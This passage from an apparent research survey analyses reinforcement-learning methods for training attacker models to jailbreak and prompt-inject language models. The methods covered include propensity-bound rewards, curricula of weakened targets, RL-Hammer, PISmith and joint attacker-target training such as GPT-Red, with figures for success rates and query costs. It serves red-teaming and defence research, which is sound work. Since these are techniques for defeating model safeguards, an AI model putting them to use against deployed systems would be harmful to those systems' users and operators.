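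| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| Scores summed first | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% |
| Attacker and target alternate every step instead of every ten | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% |
| Attacker starts without earlier training | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a sharp increase on WildJailbreak and DAN when they summed the scores first. But every gap between the first two rows is within about one standard deviation, and three seeds are too few to tell whether such gaps are real. The averages all differ in the expected direction, so the result is encouraging but weak.

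### The propensity bound

The comparison score and the input score both depend on a model's estimate of what might work. The propensity bound uses the target's own probabilities to measure how close it is to failing. Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced it in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that the reward for eliciting very rare behaviours was too sparse, so the team sampled responses from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward.

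The proposal model shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. It may be, for example, a modified copy of the target that refuses less often. For each test input x, the program samples a response y from the proposal, and the judge gives it a score S. The program then corrects for how likely the original target was to write the same response. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, who tested the bound against a curriculum of weakened targets, give the reward as

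λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target assigns to the response (not the success rate), q(y | x) is the probability that the proposal assigns to it, and λ sets the weight of the judge's score. Burzyński and colleagues shift the judge's scores so that −100 is a complete failure and 0 is a full success.

#### Deriving the bound

The reward is a lower bound, on average, for the quantity

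L(x) = log E[exp(λ · S(x, y))], with y sampled from the target

A full success for the attacker contributes exp(0) = 1 to this average, and a complete failure contributes exp(−100λ), which is practically zero when λ is around 1. If every response is one or the other, L(x) is therefore almost exactly the logarithm of the attacker's success rate on input x.

Estimating L(x) directly would require the target to produce some successes. To avoid this, multiply and divide each term by q(y | x):

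L(x) = log Σ q(y | x) · [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · exp(λ · S(x, y))

The sum is now an average over responses from the proposal. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

L(x) ≥ E[λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)], with y sampled from the proposal

The right-hand side is the average reward. *Iterative Self-Incentivization Empowers Large Language Models as Agentic Searchers* (2025) derives the same kind of bound for training models to search for information, and shows that it is exact only when the proposal chooses each response in proportion to its probability under the target times its reward. Here that product is p(y | x) · exp(λ · S(x, y)), so the ideal proposal produces the responses that the target gives on the rare occasions when it fails. The gap between L(x) and the bound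 is the proposal's Kullback–Leibler divergence from this ideal, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

#### A numerical example

In this example, test input A makes the target fail 0.1% of the time and test input B 1% of the time. For simplicity, there are only two possible responses, a bad response and a refusal, and the proposal gives the bad response 90% of the time for both inputs. With λ = 0.1, a refusal incurs a 10-point penalty. Logarithms are natural.

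| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability of the bad response | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Reward if the proposal gives the bad response | −6.80 | −4.50 |
| Reward if the proposal refuses | −7.70 | −7.71 |
| Average reward | −6.89 | −4.82 |
| Exact value of L | −6.86 | −4.60 |

With direct sampling, the target would most likely refuse both inputs, and the attacker would get the same reward for each. The propensity bound can distinguish them using one response per input from the proposal. When the proposal gives the bad response to both, which happens 81% of the time, the rewards differ by 2.3 points, and the attacker learns that input B is better even though the target itself has never failed.

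#### Where the bound breaks down

The program needs the target's probability for every token of a response that the target did not generate. Developers can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model or their own company's model, but not for a target that returns only text. Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* accordingly lists only open-weight targets, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

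The proposal must also resemble the target closely enough for better inputs to raise the reward. Suppose the target fails by writing one particular bad response, but the proposal nearly always writes a different one that the target would almost never produce. The bound is still correct but very low, and the average reward hardly changes even if a better input makes the target's own bad response ten times as likely.

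Long responses make this worse because the correction adds up over tokens. If the target assigns the tokens of a 600-token response log-probabilities that average 0.2 lower than the proposal's, the total correction is −120. With λ at 1.1, a bad response then gets a reward of −120, while an input to which both models give the same harmless answer gets about −110 because its correction is near zero. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward for finding inputs on which the two models agree, even though neither fails.

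A larger λ removes that incentive but gives the attacker a new one, which is to make the proposal misbehave regardless of what the target would do. At λ = 2.5, a full success scores 250 points more than a complete failure, so the attacker can gain most of the reward this way.

Burzyński and colleagues found that results depended heavily on this setting. They used a combined version of the reward, which also samples one response from the target and keeps the larger of two values:

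max(reward from the proposal's response, λ · S for the target's response) − log 2

The exponential of each value is an unbiased estimate of the same average, exp(L(x)). The logarithm of the mean of two positive numbers is at most log 2 below the logarithm of the larger one, so the combined reward is still a lower bound. This reward becomes more useful once the target starts to fail by itself.

They tried six values of λ on one difficult behaviour. The trained attacker succeeded on 19.9% of attempts with λ at 1.1, on 0.8% at 1.3, and on none at 0.9, 1.5, 1.7 or 2.5. The original version of the reward failed at all five values they tried. They evaluated only one final attacker for each setting, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Still, a developer should expect to need several training runs to find a suitable λ.

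Even a perfectly tight propensity bound changes the attacker's training objective, because it rewards the average logarithm of the success rate. Suppose half of one attacker's inputs work 50% of the time and the other half work one time in a million. Its overall success rate is 25%, and its average logarithm is −7.3. A second attacker whose inputs all work 1% of the time has an average logarithm of −4.6, so it gets a higher reward under the bound although it succeeds far less often. The logarithm does help early in training, because an improvement from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the reward as much as one from 1% to 10%.

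### Training only on safety-critical moments

Researchers who test driverless cars faced the problem of rare failures before most of this work on language models. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that measuring a car's crash rate takes an enormous amount of driving. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the surrounding vehicles in a simulation to make dangerous manoeuvres when these might cause a crash.

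Most moments of a drive carry no such risk. Their method removes those moments from the training data and joins the remaining ones together, so the learner trains only on safety-critical states. This addresses a different source of noise from the substitute scores. As with the tokens of a test input, the policy gradient multiplies a drive's single outcome by the sum of the score vectors for every step:

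r · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

If the action at step t cannot affect the outcome, r · s_t averages to zero but still adds noise to each update. Removing all such steps therefore reduces the variance of the update without changing its average. If every step contributes an equal and independent amount of noise, the variance is proportional to the number of steps kept. Keeping one step in a thousand would then reduce the variance a thousandfold, far more than subtracting a baseline can when successes are rare.

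Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated vehicles. They report that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. That figure describes how quickly the trained vehicles can be used to measure a crash rate, not how much faster they learned. Because these vehicles cause more crashes than normal drivers would, the method weights each result by how likely it would be in real traffic. The propensity bound includes a similar correction for samples drawn from a model that fails more readily.

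Removing uneventful steps would suit attacks that unfold over many of the target's actions, most of which have nothing to do with the planted instruction. For example, a program could drop the steps that come after the outcome is certain. It is much harder to tell which tokens matter within a single test input, because text has no measurement comparable to the distance and speed that show when two cars are in danger of colliding. Removing uneventful moments also makes rare successes more informative but does not distinguish between failures, because a simulation without a crash would still have a reward of zero under a pass-or-fail rule.

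## Training against easier targets first

A developer can make success more common by training against an easier target, without adding a second score or changing the pass-or-fail test or the baseline. An attacker that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts against a defended model may succeed on half of them against an undefended one, which gives GRPO many successes and failures to compare. But the attacker then learns to beat the undefended model rather than the one the developer needs to test.

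### How much skill carries over

A target can also be too easy, because when every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards are all the same, just as they are when every attempt fails. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups have mixed rewards when the success rate is 50%, but only 57% do at 90% and 8% at 99%.

An attacker trained against an easier target learns only to beat that target, even if its difficulty is ideal. Suppose every text that beats the original target also beats the easy one, and training multiplies the probability of every text that beats the easy target by the same factor. If half of the attacker's texts beat the easy target at the start, this factor cannot exceed two. A success rate of 0.1% against the original target could then rise to at most 0.2%, even if the attacker learned to beat the easy target every time.

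A sequence of targets can do much better. Suppose there are five targets, ending with the original, and a quarter of the attacker's texts beat the first, a quarter of those also beat the second, and so on. Only about 0.1% of the texts beat the original. But an attacker that learns to beat each target in turn starts on the next one with a success rate of 25%, so it never faces a sparse reward.

In practice, an attacker tends to settle on a few successful texts rather than raising the probability of all of them equally, and those few might not include one that beats the original target.

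### An easy and a hard target at the same time

Wen and colleagues ran into this problem while developing RL-Hammer. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker on InjecAgent. At each step, the attacker made eight attempts at each of eight goals, and a program checked whether the target carried out the planted action. Plain GRPO reached about 60% success against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but stayed near zero against defended and commercial models.

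Training the attacker against an easy model first and then switching to a hard one did not help. Against GPT-4o, the attacker's rewards stayed near zero even with further training. Partway through training against the easy model, the attacker occasionally found strategies that also worked on a robust model, but a reward based only on the easy model does not favor these strategies over ones that work only on the easy model.

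Wen and colleagues therefore tested every input on both models and gave the attacker a shared reward:

reward = α · (beats the hard target) + (1 − α) · (beats the easy target)

Each bracket is 1 or 0, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the reward is the fraction of targets the input succeeds against. The average update is α times the gradient of success on the hard target plus 1 − α times the gradient of success on the easy one. While successes on the hard target are rare, almost all of the update comes from the easy target.

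The table shows the advantages under GRPO for three possible groups of eight, with equal weights.

| Results in the group | Beats neither | Beats only the easy target | Beats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 beat neither, 2 only the easy target | −0.58 | 1.73 | – |
| 4 beat neither, 3 only the easy target, 1 both | −0.90 | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| 7 beat only the easy target, 1 both | – | −0.38 | 2.65 |

In the second group, the input that beats both targets gets almost four times the advantage of one that beats only the easy target, so the attacker is more likely to keep a strategy that transfers. Once every attempt beats the easy target, that target no longer helps distinguish between them. The advantages in the last row are the same as for one success and seven failures, and if no attempt beats the hard target, the attacker learns nothing from the group. The attacker therefore needs to find strategies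 that transfer to the hard target before all its attempts beat the easy one.

In practice it usually did. The next table gives success rates on 100 test cases for attackers trained on different targets.

| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta-SecAlign-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| Llama and Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98% | 98% | 11% |
| Llama and GPT-4o | 98% | 14% | 98% |

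The attacker trained only on Llama did fairly well against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended version of the same Llama model, but failed completely against the unrelated GPT-4o. An easy target is probably more useful the more closely it resembles the model that needs testing.

Wen and colleagues trained attackers on seven hard targets in this way, with success rates from 72% to 98%. The lowest rate was against GPT-5, for which they also trained against GPT-5-mini. Without GPT-5 in training, the attacker beat GPT-5-mini 92% of the time and never beat GPT-5. With both in training, it beat GPT-5 72% of the time but GPT-5-mini only 29%. Texts that beat a harder model therefore don't always beat an easier one, contrary to the assumption in the simple model above.

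Besides adding the second target, Wen and colleagues changed plain GRPO by removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They found that even a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, clearly lowered the attacker's rewards. But a separate comparison supports the effect of the second target. Rewards stayed near zero throughout training against the robust model alone, but with both models they rose first on the easy one and then on the robust one. The shared reward also worked much better than an all-or-nothing version.

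The results were weaker on AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools. The attacker succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers gave the same instructions to the agents openly, as if they came from the user, the agents carried out only 63% and 40% of them. Much of the attacker's failure was therefore due to the agents' limited ability to do the tasks.

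### PISmith's criticism

Yin and colleagues object that training on two targets takes more resources and does not solve the underlying problem of learning from rare successes. They suggest that an undefended model and a strongly defended one may give the attacker mismatched signals, in which case the two gradients of the shared reward would point in different directions.

The PISmith paper trained its own method, PISmith, and RL-Hammer with the same attacker model and the same 100 examples, then tested both against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Over 13 benchmarks, the mean success rate of a single attempt was 0.48 for RL-Hammer and 0.87 for PISmith. With ten attempts per case, the share of cases with at least one success was 0.70 for RL-Hammer and 1.0 for PISmith.

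The size of the gap varied widely by benchmark. On the benchmark that supplied the training examples, RL-Hammer succeeded on 78% of single attempts and PISmith on 94%. On a benchmark with long documents, where the user had asked for only the answer, the figures were 1% and 61%. The two methods were close on InjecAgent, where RL-Hammer scored 86% to 98% against four targets and PISmith scored 95% to 100%.

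RL-Hammer's attacker had thus learned to beat the defended model in familiar conditions but often failed when the task changed. Mismatched signals or a lack of variety in its attacks could explain this. Wen and colleagues report that their attackers tend to settle on a single pattern for all goals, which PISmith's entropy bonus works against. The comparison shows that training against an easy target helps, since plain GRPO averaged only 0.05 in the same test, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

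### A sequence of target versions

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo and colleagues trained an attacker on progressively stronger copies of a target. Burzyński and colleagues later turned this idea into a method called Curriculum of Models and compared it directly with other ways of handling sparse rewards.

The curriculum uses six versions of the target, from one that readily shows the unwanted behaviour to the original. The attacker trains with GRPO in groups of 64, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100. When the mean score of the latest group reaches 60, training moves to the next version, so the group mean is both the baseline and the signal to advance. After each move, the attacker's rewards drop, then recover as it adapts.

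#### One goal at a time

For the main test, Burzyński and colleagues chose goals that were hard but possible. An attacker without reinforcement learning never succeeded in about 5,100 attempts at each goal against the original target, but succeeded readily against an easier version. They used four such goals for Gemma 4 31B, which they tested with and without reasoning, and four for gpt-oss-120b. This gave twelve settings, with three training runs per method in each.

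The table gives the range of mean success rates over the four goals for each target. An attempt counted as a success only if the response received the full score of 100.

| Original target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 0% | 0–10% | 0.4–50% |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0.3–34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0–16% | 0% | 26–61% |

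The curriculum had the highest mean in all twelve settings. Direct training on the original target scored above zero in only one of them, where it reached 16% and the curriculum reached 59%. Direct training did this poorly despite the advantage of an attacker that had first been trained not to decline the task.

Some of the curriculum's wins are very small. In three of the settings with Gemma 4, its mean success rate was below 1%, with two, three and seven successes in 768 attempts. The rates are low partly because the definition of success is strict. In the same settings, 47% to 80% of responses met at least four of the judge's six content criteria. The attackers had mostly learned to get past the target's refusals but seldom obtained a complete response. The rule for advancing may contribute to this, since a group can reach a mean score of 60 without a single full score.

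The choice of goals also favours a curriculum, because it ensures that attacks almost never succeed at the start of direct training but often succeed against an easier version of the target. Burzyński and colleagues also ran the methods against gpt-oss-120b, using the four goals they had selected for Gemma 4, which were not necessarily hard for the new target. On three of them, direct training reached 86% to 91%, slightly more than the curriculum's 81% to 88%. On the fourth, direct training scored zero and the curriculum 71%. A curriculum seems to add little unless direct training has too few successes to get started, in which case it can help a lot.

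The judge is another source of uncertainty. gpt-oss-120b was the judge even when it was also the target, and other judges tended to give its responses lower scores. In 78% to 90% of cases, different judges agreed on whether a response passed.

#### How large the steps can be

Burzyński and colleagues varied the settings on one further goal, with three runs per setting. With only three versions of the target, every run reached the original target but failed against it. Six and eleven versions worked about equally well. This fits the simple model above, in which mastering one target gives a useful success rate on the next only if enough of the attacker's texts beat both.

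The threshold for advancing mattered less. With the threshold at a mean score of 20, one of the three runs failed before it reached the original target, presumably because the attacker moved on before it had learned enough. Thresholds from 40 to 90 gave similar final scores, but at 90 the attacker took almost twice as many steps to reach the original target as at 60.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model had little effect on the score at coefficients from 0 to 1, but two of the three runs failed early at a coefficient of 2. Without the penalty, two runs ended with almost no variety in the attacker's texts, so Wen and colleagues' advice to remove it may not suit every attacker.

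#### Why the propensity bound failed on single goals

The propensity bound rates an input by how likely the original target is to give a bad response written by a more compliant model. It scored above zero in only one of the twelve settings. In many runs, the attacker was still refusing to write test inputs at the end of training.

Burzyński and colleagues tried two remedies on one goal for gpt-oss-120b. When they gave the attacker the same preliminary training as in the direct runs, it stopped declining, but only one of three runs had any successes. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the attackers still often declined, and no run had any successes. A larger group gives a more precise mean and more comparisons, but it doesn't change which texts earn higher rewards or make each attempt more likely to yield a text the attacker hardly ever produces.

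### Goals of mixed difficulty

The ranking changed when Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight goals together and tested it on 39 others. The curriculum tracks progress on each goal separately, so the attacker can face the original target on one goal and an easier version on another. The table gives mean success rates on the 39 new goals.

| Original target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
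|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The propensity bound did best on both targets, and direct training slightly outperformed the curriculum on gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues consider this consistent with Transluce's earlier hypothesis that goals of mixed difficulty provide a natural curriculum. The attacker first learns from the easy goals, where its groups have mixed rewards. Because it uses the same parameters for every goal, what it learns can raise its success rate on harder goals until their groups also have mixed rewards. Nobody has to order the goals, since groups with uniform rewards contribute nothing to training.

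Easy goals dominate the average policy-gradient update, so the attacker tends to learn them first. This order is sensible if skills transfer between goals, but otherwise the attacker only gets better at the easy ones.

The number of attempts alone probably does not explain why training on several goals worked. With several goals, each step of training with the propensity bound used four groups of 64, or 256 attempts. The single-goal test also used 256 attempts, in one larger group, and had no success.

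Still, the averages are weak evidence about the hardest goals, because many of the goals were easy for gpt-oss-120b and the attacker succeeded on them before any reinforcement learning. A natural curriculum also needs some goals that the attacker can already achieve at the start. Against Gemma 4, two of the three direct runs had essentially no success, even with eight goals.

### Training the attacker and the target together

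A target that is still learning can also provide a curriculum. In joint training, often called self-play, the attacker's reward rises when an attack succeeds, and the target's rises when the attack fails. At first, a weak attacker faces a weak target, and each becomes a harder opponent as it learns.

When the attacker and target train together, the attack success rate p determines how much both can learn. If the attacker's reward r is either 0 or 1 and the target's is 1 − r, both rewards have variance p(1 − p). When attacks rarely succeed, the rewards within nearly every group are therefore identical for both models. A target that gets ahead early leaves the attacker with almost nothing to learn from, and soon stops improving too. It may look robust even though it has only learned to resist a weak attacker.

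Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the target tends to win when neither model has had earlier training, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first, so that some of its attacks succeeded from the start of joint training. They also rewarded the target for answering harmless requests, because a target that refused everything would reduce the attacker's success rate to zero without learning to recognise attacks. They report that an earlier project, AdvGame, found GRPO unstable in joint training, but that their own runs were stable.

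Joint training also makes some baselines outdated. Suppose the attacker succeeds half the time, then the target learns to resist its main strategy and the success rate falls to 5%. If the baseline is still 0.5, the attacker needs about five times as many attempts as it would with a baseline of 0.05 to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, assuming score vectors of equal length. A group mean adjusts at the next step, while running averages, stored estimates for each goal and critics take longer.

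Old attempts can also have outdated rewards, because the importance ratio corrects for later changes in the attacker's policy but not in the target. An input that succeeded ten steps ago still has a reward of 1, even if the current target would resist it. A developer can avoid this by training the attacker and target in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues switched between them every ten steps.

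### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example of joint training. In each round, the training program selects a task, a target model and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as a file or a web search result. The attacker can test inputs on the target before submitting a final one. Invalid attacks get no reward. For prompt injection, the attacker's reward depends on whether the final attack achieves its goal, and the target's reward depends on whether it resists the attack and completes the user's task.

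The trial queries make success less rare. If a single input works 1% of the time, an attacker that can test 50 independent inputs per attempt finds a working one in about 39% of attempts. Each attempt takes many more queries, but the attacker can also learn from each response. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that refining attacks in sequence succeeded more often than making the same number of independent tries.

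The researchers studied how training progressed in smaller experiments, with an internal model as the attacker and a small GPT-5-series model as the target. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy, fell when the target learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. The success rate during training is a poor measure of the attacker's skill because it can fall while both models improve. To measure the attacker's progress separately from the target's, the researchers tested attackers from different stages of training against targets from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the target.

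An attacker trained against a fixed target did well mainly against that target and was more likely to repeat one strategy. Even in joint training, using a single target often led to a narrow range of attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that using a varied population of targets made attacks less narrow, because no single attack worked on every target. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that beat one model often failed against others.

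GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its targets included GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. The older, weaker models may have acted as a curriculum, much like the easy model in RL-Hammer, though OpenAI has not tested this separately. A developer training an attacker against GPT-5.6, which resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, could use the same models as easier targets.

OpenAI has published GPT-Red's training loop, the general form of its rewards, the kinds of tasks and the starting model. It describes the computing power used only by comparison with its other training runs. It has not disclosed the reinforcement-learning algorithm, baseline, group size, number of queries or initial success rate. The paper says that earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train production models from GPT-5.2 onwards, while OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the first. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal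 use, so outside researchers cannot examine it. GPT-Red shows that joint training can work on a very large scale, but not which baseline suits an attacker best.

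## How many queries training needs and what it finds

A method's sample efficiency is the number of times it must query the target to get a given result. The result may be a single failure, many kinds of failure, or an estimate of how often the target fails. Training an attacker helps much more with some of these than with others.

### When training pays for itself

An untrained attacker with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success, which is 100 attempts at a rate of 1% and 2,000 at 0.05%. With one goal and a pass-or-fail reward, training can hardly reduce this number, because the attacker barely changes before its first success. To succeed sooner, it needs another source of information, such as successes on other goals, an easier target or a graded reward.

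Training pays off when the developer needs many failures, for example as training data for the next model. Suppose training takes T queries and raises the success rate from p to p′. Collecting K failures then takes K/p queries without training and T + K/p′ with it. The two are equal when

K = T / (1/p − 1/p′)

PISmith used 15,000 training queries and reached a final success rate of 87%. If the untrained attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time, training saves queries for anyone who needs more than 15 failures. That threshold rises to about 150 if the untrained attacker succeeds 1% of the time, and to about 1,700 at 10%. Counting the failures found during training would lower these thresholds slightly.

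Wen and colleagues describe the number of queries as RL-Hammer's main drawback, and warn that a provider may ban a user who sends so many adversarial queries. Their settings imply 99,200 attempts, with eight for each of 310 training examples in each of 40 passes, and each attempt goes to both an easy and a hard target. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, used 102,400 queries to search for categories of ordinary questions that bring out unwanted behaviour.

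The last column of the table gives the success rate at which plain sampling with the same budget would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

| Training run | Queries to the main target | Success rate at which sampling would probably suffice |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject, one task | up to 260 | 1.2% |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| Tava, one run | 36,864 | 0.008% |
| RL-Hammer | 99,200 | 0.003% |
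| Abstractive red-teaming | 102,400 | 0.003% |

Even an attacker that succeeds only 0.05% of the time would probably find a failure by sampling alone within any of these budgets except AutoInject's.

### Searching for categories of questions

Most trained attackers look for an exact text that makes the target fail. Rahn and colleagues wanted failures that ordinary users might run into, so their attacker describes a type of question, such as questions in English about dogs. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, writes 16 questions that fit the description. The target answers them all, so each attempt takes 16 queries. A reward model then scores how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist."

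The reward is graded. Rahn and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of answers, for which a language model had chosen the worse one. If two answers' scores differ by d, the estimated probability that the higher-scoring one is worse is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 1 corresponds to 73% and a difference of 3 to 95%. Two harmless answers normally get different scores, so the reward is not sparse.

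The attacker trains with a leave-one-out baseline in groups of two, so the baseline for each category is the other category's score. Each step uses eight groups, or 256 queries, which allows 400 steps. The small groups add avoidable noise. This attacker has no separate goals, so all 16 categories in a step come from the same distribution, and the average score of the other 15 could serve as the baseline for each. If scores and score vectors are unrelated, this would cut the variance of the update by 47% without extra queries.

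Rahn and colleagues compared this attacker with two methods that change no weights. The first, random sampling, draws categories from the untrained attacker and keeps the best, which they liken to "simulating a deployment". The second, iterative search, keeps the five highest-scoring questions found so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a category based on what these five have in common, and the program then tries new questions from that category, from broader versions of it and from random categories.

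The table gives the mean score of the best category after 102,400 queries, averaged over three runs. Scores are comparable only within a principle, because each principle has its own reward model.

| Target and principle | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abuse | 0.4 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
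| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, illegal activity | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, religious discrimination | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, abuse | −1.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Both searches beat random sampling in all 24 combinations of target and principle. Reinforcement learning ended higher than the iterative search in 19 of them, though some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. The iterative search found high-scoring categories with far fewer queries. A capable language model can identify what five examples have in common by reading them, whereas a policy gradient gets one number per category and has to average over many categories. The trained attacker had only eight billion parameters and the iterative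 search used a much stronger model, so the results don't compare the algorithms alone.

Reinforcement learning also reached its higher scores partly by narrowing its categories. They often grew to ten or more conditions, and the questions within them became more alike, while the iterative search used a fixed number of conditions. Fewer real users would ask a question that meets ten conditions, so a broader category with a slightly lower score may be more useful to a developer who wants to know what will go wrong after release.

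### Training on the best of several tries

Rahn and colleagues judged each category by the mean of its 16 scores. They found that training the attacker on the maximum score led to categories with higher means than training it on the mean.

An example suggests why. Suppose all 16 answers in category A score −1.4, while in category B fifteen score −2 and one scores 6. The means are −1.4 and −1.5, so training on the mean slightly favours A, although only B contains a serious violation. The maximums are −1.4 and 6, so training on the maximum strongly favours B. Once the attacker writes more categories like B, it can narrow them until violations are common, and the mean rises too. The maximum would have little advantage if scores were pass-or-fail and violations were rare, because 16 answers would seldom contain more than one violation. The maximum would then nearly always be 16 times the mean,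 and training on it would mostly enlarge the steps.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the corresponding objective is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

The factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) is the weight that the objective puts on a goal. It equals k when p is zero and falls towards zero as p approaches 1, so hard goals count for more. But ∇p also contains a factor of p, so a goal's full contribution to the update is

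k · p · (1 − p)^(k−1) · (mean score vector of successes)

The number in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly one of k attempts succeeds. It is highest at p = 1/k.

| Success rate | Weight, k = 8 | Contribution, k = 1 | Contribution, k = 8 | Contribution, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
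| 0.05% | 8.0 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 8, a goal with a 1% success rate contributes more than twice as much as one with a 50% success rate, whereas under the plain objective it contributes a fiftieth as much. A goal that never succeeds has the largest weight but still contributes nothing. A goal with a 0.05% success rate contributes eight times as much as under the plain objective, but its noise also grows eightfold, so the attacker needs as many attempts as before to learn from it.

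Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to estimate this gradient from any group of at least k attempts. The version with the least noise in their toy experiment considers every subset of k attempts and credits each attempt for how much it raises the subset's best reward. A success therefore earns credit only in subsets where all the other attempts failed. With eight attempts and k = 4, a lone success has a weight of 0.5, while each of four successes has a weight of 0.06. Failures have a weight of zero, so a group without a success leaves the attacker unchanged.

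The table gives the share of mathematics problems solved after training for a single try (k = 1) and after training for eight tries (k = 8).

| Model | One try, k = 1 | One try, k = 8 | Within 16 tries, k = 1 | Within 16 tries, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |

The models solved a wider range of problems but lost a little single-try accuracy. Walder and Karkhanis also report that the method restarted learning on hard problem sets where ordinary training had stalled. Their formula implies that those sets produced at least an occasional success.

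In red-teaming, pass@k suits a developer who wants at least one failure for every goal. It does not reward variety, since an attacker with one text that always works already has a pass@k of 1. It may still slow the loss of variety, because it stops reinforcing successes once the attacker succeeds often.

### A higher success rate can mean fewer discoveries

Suppose a target has five unrelated weaknesses, and an untrained attacker hits each of them on 0.2% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts it finds 4.3 of the five on average. Training then produces an attacker that exploits one weakness on 90% of its attempts and hits each of the others on only 0.01%. The trained attacker succeeds about 90 times as often, but in 1,000 attempts it finds only 1.4 of the five on average.

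Tava measured a loss of this kind while trying to reproduce the drop in variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen with AdvGRPO. The experiment used a simpler reward, for success alone. In each of three runs, a 14-billion-parameter attacker received 24 updates and its target received 12. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight texts for each of 26 test goals, and a separate model measured how much the texts for each goal differed in meaning.

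| | Before training | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Goals where the first attempt succeeded | 0–4% | 58–81% |
| Near-duplicate pairs of texts | 0–5% | 13–21% |
| Training groups with mixed rewards | 39% | 89% |

The first two rows give ranges over the three runs, with success measured against the original target. The third compares early with late training.

The attacks lost variety only after some training. In two of the runs, the spread of the texts rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value before falling below two-thirds of that starting value. One family of strategies grew from 14% of successful attempts early in training to 63% at the end. The share of mixed groups more than doubled over the same period, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen training improve while the attacks became less varied.

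Some of the measured loss comes from length, because the attacker's texts grew to as much as twice their original length and the measuring model tends to rate longer texts as more similar. When Tava compared texts of similar length, the final loss was about 30% instead of 38%. The experiment had no comparison run with a fixed target or a different reward, so it can't show what caused the narrowing. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the loss look more certain than it is.

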